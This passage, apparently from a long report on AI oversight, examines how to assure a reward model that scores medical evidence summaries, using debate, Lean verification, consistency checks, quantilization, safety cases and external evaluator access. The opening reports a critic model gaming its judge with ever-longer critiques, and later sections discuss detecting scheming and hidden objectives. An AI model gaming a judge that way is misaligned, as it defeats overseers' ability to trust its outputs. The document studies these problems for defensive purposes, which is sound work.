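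However, the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also ruled out some longer explanations that might have helped. Even without knowing the answers, developers could notice a critic that always wins, but one that won only slightly too often would be much harder to detect on summaries of two thousand papers.

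If debate works, the designers can train and test their reward model on more accurate verdicts, but the model may then be predicting what a judge would conclude after a debate.

### Formal verification and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides the clearest case of an output that evaluators became able to judge. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

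They could do this because people had to judge only the statement and the checker. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that other checks found the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

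The checkers needed scrutiny too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that every Lean proof must pass. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. The community used this checker and another like it on the Riemann proof.

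This is about as close to certification as anything can come. It still assumes that the statement means what mathematicians think it means, that set theory is sound, and that many independent programs and computers did not all make the same mistake. People can examine each assumption without reading the 17 million lines.

The statement can be harder to judge than it was here. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

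For the summary scorer, a computer could check that every cited paper exists, that the numbers match the papers' tables and that the summary combined them without arithmetic errors. But there is no accepted formal definition of giving strong and weak studies the right weight. The designers could substitute a rule, such as giving more weight to trials with more precise results. A computer could then confirm that a summary follows the rule, but not that the rule suits a field whose largest trials are badly designed.

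Even when a mathematical proof has been verified, people still have to judge how much understanding it provides. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called this "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and insight. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof shows how large the gap between solving a problem and understanding the solution can be. On November 22, after the formal proof had passed its checks, the draft guide was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

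Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medalists that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. A reward model that scored proofs for correctness could now be checked reliably, but one that scored them for insight would still need mathematicians' opinions.

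### Waiting for outcomes

Developers can check forecasts and some other outputs by waiting to see what happens. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on consequences, such as the result of a game or a visible change in a computer system. These rewards don't require a person to judge each output.

A similar test could apply to a summary of medical evidence. If the summary concludes that a drug prevents strokes, a large new trial may later show whether that is true. But the trial tests only the conclusion, while the designers want to know whether the summary was faithful to the papers available at the time. A careless summary can be right by luck, and even a faithful one can be wrong if the early studies were misleading.

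With enough outcomes, luck matters less. Suppose later trials confirm 80% of the conclusions that one reward model favors and 65% of those that another favors. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the designers would need about 140 outcomes for each model. If the trials take five years, developers will probably have replaced both models by then.

Some outcomes never appear. When a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would commit another crime if released, as Fluri and colleagues point out. The same is true of a summary that persuades doctors to abandon a treatment, if nobody runs another trial of it. Waiting for outcomes also doesn't protect against errors that cause irreversible damage.

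### Checking answers against each other

Developers who can't wait can still look for answers that contradict each other, as Fluri and colleagues did with a chess program in 2023. They used an optimization procedure to search for positions that the program rated inconsistently, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random sampling. Developers should therefore search for contradictions deliberately rather than rely on random tests.

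*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A bettor sells it a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, and each ticket pays a dollar if its candidate wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.00, for a profit of at least 20 cents. Models that did better on these checks also tended to make more accurate forecasts, so consistency gave some evidence of accuracy before the outcomes were known.

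The summary scorer's designers could take a summary of two thousand papers and write three versions that differ only in their main conclusion, so at most one can be faithful. Suppose the scorer gave every faithful short summary a score above 1.5 and every unfaithful one a score below 1.5. The table shows two possible sets of scores for the three long versions.

| Main conclusion | First possible result | Second possible result |
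|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces deaths | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The drug makes no difference | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| The drug increases deaths | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first result, two incompatible conclusions both received high scores, so at least one score is wrong. The second result contains no contradiction, but the papers may still show that the drug makes no difference. If the experts already believed that the drug works, they would approve the first version and reject the other two, and a model that predicts their approval would produce the second result.

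Developers can also train a model to be consistent, which makes passing a consistency test weaker evidence. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes rewarding an AI judge when its overall verdict fits the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. If those separate verdicts are wrong, the judge can earn the reward for a wrong overall verdict that matches them.

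*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a related problem when models learned mathematics without access to the correct answers. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer raised its score on one benchmark by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 for agreeing with a panel of other models and 5.5 for matching the correct answers. The paper attributes the smaller gain from self-agreement to systematic errors that a model's repeated answers share. The gap was smaller for a larger model, which gained 9.0 points from agreeing with itself and 10.5 from matching the correct answers.

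### When some outputs stay uncheckable

All of these methods can reduce the number of uncheckable outputs, and the Riemann proof shows that the reduction can be enormous. But some problems remain out of reach in principle. Even ideal debate with a polynomial-time judge covers only PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and some problems provably need more.

Practical limits probably matter sooner. An output stays uncheckable if nobody can break the question into parts that a judge can settle, state the standard precisely enough for a computer to check, or observe a relevant outcome in time. More capable AI can help with checking, but developers will also use it to produce longer and harder outputs. In earlier work that Elasky and colleagues review, debate did better than three other forms of oversight at a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less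 often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Developers can avoid the problem by using the reward model only on outputs they can check. If they want it to score everything, some uncheckable outputs will remain. In the case of the summary scorer, these methods could let the experts check citations, figures and any contradiction that a critic can point to. The experts could check for important omissions only to the extent that a critic or debater would have found them. They still couldn't check whether the summary gives two thousand studies the right weight, unless the designers accept a simpler rule as a substitute for correct weighting.

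## What assurance is still possible, and how should it be stated?

Designers who can't certify their summary scorer on two thousand papers can still offer narrower assurances about it. They can put an upper bound on how often it fails on the kind of summary they tested, limit how much harm a wrong score can do, or decline to use a score when several scorers disagree. Each of these assurances depends on an assumption, which the designers should state with it.

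### Failure rates on the tested kind of summary

For n independent random tests without a failure, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for a small failure rate p gives the general form of the earlier 95% limits:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so two failures in 10,000 tests still support a limit of 0.063%.

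An honest statement of the result might read: "With 95% confidence, the scorer misjudges fewer than 0.03% of five-paper medical summaries from this language model, measured against our experts' verdicts." The designers would need new tests if they retrained the scorer, moved to economics papers or replaced the language model.

A limit on the failure rate for one source of summaries sometimes extends to a new source. If the new source produces each summary at most B times as often as the tested source did, its failure rate is at most B times as high. With B = 5, a limit of 0.03% becomes 0.15%. This doesn't work for summaries of two thousand papers, because the tested source never produced any, so no value of B is large enough.

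### Limits on optimization

Choosing summaries by their scores also changes which ones users receive. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how large that change can be. A q-quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the drafts a language model writes before training against the scorer. It then picks a draft at random from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of drafts.

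Let P(x) be the base probability of draft x, and let H(x) be the harm it would do, which can't be negative. The kept drafts together had probability q, so each one's probability rises from P(x) to P(x)/q, and the probability of every other draft falls to zero. Therefore

expected harm = (1/q) × sum over kept drafts of P(x)H(x) ≤ (1/q) × sum over all drafts of P(x)H(x)

The last sum is the base harm, which is the expected harm from a draft picked at random without using the scores. If the base harm is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.01.

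The bound holds however bad the scorer is. In the worst case, every harmful draft scores in the top 1%, and the expected harm is exactly 100 times the base harm. The designers therefore don't need to know whether the scorer tracks truth or predicts approval to rely on the bound.

Best-of-N has a similar bound, with N in place of 1/q, because it can select only from the N drafts generated. In the earlier example, where one draft in a thousand was a fabrication, best-of-N with ten drafts selected a fabrication about 1% of the time, as would a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Training a language model against the score without restraint has no such bound.

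A smaller q gives higher-scoring summaries but a weaker bound. The table measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| q | Bound if the base harm is 0.0001 | Bound if the base harm is 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 (no protection) |

The designers have to know the base harm to use the table. If each draft is either harmless or maximally harmful, they would have to check about 30,000 drafts and find no harmful ones to show with 95% confidence that the base harm is below 0.0001. They can't audit drafts that cover two thousand papers, so they would have to assume that unfaithful drafts are as rare at that length as at lengths they can audit. If the true base harm were 0.005, their bound of 0.01 would have to be 0.5.

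So quantilization replaces an assumption about the scorer with one about the model that writes the drafts. The second assumption may be easier to defend, since nobody has optimized those drafts against this scorer. But developers have usually trained such a model against some other reward model, and that training may have taught it to write convincing errors.

The bound also covers only one choice. If a system writes a summary in three stages and uses a quantilizer with q = 0.01 at each stage, a harmful combination could become up to a million times as likely as before. Applying the quantilizer once to whole summaries avoids this.

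### Abstention when reward models disagree

The designers could train five scorers and use a verdict only when all five agree. If at least one of the five is right about every summary, every unanimous verdict is right.

That assumption is hard to defend when all five scorers learned from the same experts. They might all have learned to predict the experts' approval, in which case they would all approve the summary that omits the contradiction between two drug trials. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it, because the models sometimes shared errors. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning. Training a language model against all five scorers would still favor summaries that exploit their shared errors.

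Disagreement between scorers sets a lower limit on their combined error rate, even where nobody knows the right verdict. If two scorers give opposite verdicts on 12% of long summaries, at least one of them is wrong each time. Their error rates on long summaries must add up to at least 12%, so one of the scorers is wrong at least 6% of the time. Perfect agreement sets no upper limit, since both could be wrong on the same summaries.

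The designers can make agreement more informative by training the scorers on different kinds of evidence. One could learn from hurried readers, another from a review team, and a third from summaries with planted omissions. The designers also need a plan for summaries on which the scorers disagree. The system could produce several shorter summaries that a review team can check, since sending the disputed ones to an expert who can't judge them would achieve little.

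### A safety case for the summary scorer

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power.

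A short safety case for the summary scorer might look like this, with invented results.

| Claim | Evidence | Bridge assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It misjudges fewer than 0.03% of five-paper summaries | 10,000 random audits found no failure | Summaries in use come from the same source as the audited ones |
| It detects faults in sixty-paper summaries that hurried readers miss | It marked down 290 of 300 summaries with obscure omissions | The faults a review team knows about resemble the ones it doesn't |
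| It scores two-thousand-paper summaries by the same method | An anomaly detector raised no alarm | The detector would react to any change of method that mattered |
| It still notices contradictions at that length | Its score fell in 180 of 200 cases when the designers deleted a known contradiction | Unknown contradictions are about as easy for it to detect as known ones |
| Choosing summaries by score doesn't make serious faults common | The system uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Seriously unfaithful drafts are rare before selection |

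The third assumption is a structural restriction in Liu's sense. It has the least support, since nobody has built such a detector for a reward model. Someone who rejects it can still accept the claim about five-paper summaries, but they couldn't tell this from a single statement that "the scorer passed extensive testing."

The designers should also record which findings would make them withdraw each claim. For example, if a later audit showed that the review team had missed a common kind of fault, the designers would have to reconsider the second and fourth rows. The current case might justify using the scorer to decide which drafts experts read first, because a wrong score there mostly wastes time, but it would hardly justify sending medical advice to doctors based on the score alone.

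### Doubts that several pieces of evidence share

A safety case can also fail by combining sound evidence badly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines this problem for a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and people use the results to judge whether the next AI system is safe. In its example, ten papers each provide evidence that the system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI agents work, people who treat them as independent will be much too confident.

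Suppose three pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption and have no other weakness, the chance is still 10%. An intermediate case is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false, which would make all three misleading, with the rest of each doubt independent. The chance that all three mislead is then about 5%, and more evidence that relies on the same assumption can't lower it below 5%.

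The effect reverses when a conclusion needs every step to hold, as the argument about two-thousand-paper summaries does.

| | Independent doubts | Partly shared doubts | Fully shared doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pieces of evidence mislead | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| At least one misleads | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |

The designers therefore have to say whether their pieces of evidence are separate arguments for the same claim or steps in one argument, and which doubts the pieces share. In the example, the same review team might label the sixty-paper summaries, supply the contradictions that the designers delete, and help tune the anomaly detector. A blind spot in that team would affect all three results.

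Bowkis and colleagues trace shared doubts to the AI agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents trained against the same reward model can inherit its systematic biases, which is a good reason not to rely on those agents to assess it. Shared doubts can also be hard to find, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. Choosing a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them.

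The paper suggests using methods from forecasting and existing safety-case work, such as networks that map how uncertainties depend on one another. It doesn't measure how strong these dependencies are in practice. The designers could at least calculate their overall doubt under several degrees of dependence and report the range.

### The policy dispute over internal evidence

Regulators face a similar question when they decide what evidence to accept from AI developers. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governance frameworks now call for evidence of properties that behavioral tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. They call a claim fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence doesn't support the step from the test result to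 the claim.

They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each one, they compared the access needed to produce the evidence it accepts with the access independent verifiers could normally get, and they call the difference the audit gap. The comparison depends partly on judgment, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are sufficient for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability. They want legal texts to state what such tests can establish and to set different standards for claims that a hidden property is absent. They also want the voluntary access that outside evaluators already receive to include internal evidence.

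Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would test a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons". The developer would supply a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out cases. The developer would also have to show that disabling certain components reduces refusals by a set amount, and that the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

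Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that, because probes are so limited, internal evidence might produce a new kind of fragile assurance. They respond by requiring three kinds of evidence and treating none as decisive. Bowkis and colleagues' warning applies here, because all three could rely on the same labeled examples. The pilot also requires a property that the verifier can decide on held-out cases. "Faithful to five papers" meets that requirement, but "faithful to two thousand papers" doesn't, so the pilot couldn't test the claim that the scorer's designers most need to support. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims.

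*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) objects to making an understanding of an AI system's internal workings the main condition for deployment. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, relying instead on examinations, a defined role, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a license. The paper proposes similar rules for each use of an AI system. Authorization would cover a specific domain, and independent parties would be able to check the system's work. The deployer would monitor results, name someone responsible, let affected people appeal, and specify in advance what would end the authorization.

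Strength in one of these areas can't make up for a missing one. If v₁ to v₆ record with a 1 or a 0 whether each requirement is met, the overall result is

min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

and a single 0 blocks authorization. Existing practice often falls short of this. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had a prospective study of their performance after release.

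They accept that internal inspection may be the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, but they don't think it can settle whether a use is acceptable. One clinical study they cite found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's output behavior.

The surgeon comparison is weaker for the summary scorer. A hospital can see that a patient has died, but people may never notice that a summary missed a contradiction among two thousand papers, so the scorer could keep failing without monitoring detecting it. Konrad and colleagues' rule accounts for this by withholding authorization wherever there is no plausible way to check the outputs. They would still let a system support decisions for which a named person is accountable. Accountability would give that person a reason to be careful, but would not make them better able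 to judge the summary.

The two papers lead to much the same policy for this scorer. Under both, behavioral evidence would be acceptable for five-paper summaries, but neither offers a way to approve the scorer for unsupervised use on two thousand papers. They differ more on what might eventually change that. Seth and Sankarapu hope to learn whether internal evidence can support stronger claims, while Konrad and colleagues would wait for an adequate way to check the outputs, with internal evidence as one source among several.

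### What outside assessors could see by late 2026

Either policy needs independent people with enough access to check a developer's evidence. That access grew considerably during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, meaning their unedited written reasoning. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the published account.

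In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for putting assessors inside companies. Testing only the final version of a model comes too late for some risks, because a company may already have used earlier versions internally. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

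In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. The terms in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the statements Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Announced work and access | A main limit |
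|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training checkpoints and relevant training data | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase focuses on that one run |
| Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal evaluations | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
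| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers who analyze model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

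Even broad access for an outside evaluator doesn't let the public check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

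Most of this work concerns how language models behave. Apollo comes closest to auditing a reward model when it asks whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control. An assessor of the summary scorer would need its weights, training labels and base model, and permission to alter its activations. With that access, the assessor could check the designers' internal evidence independently.
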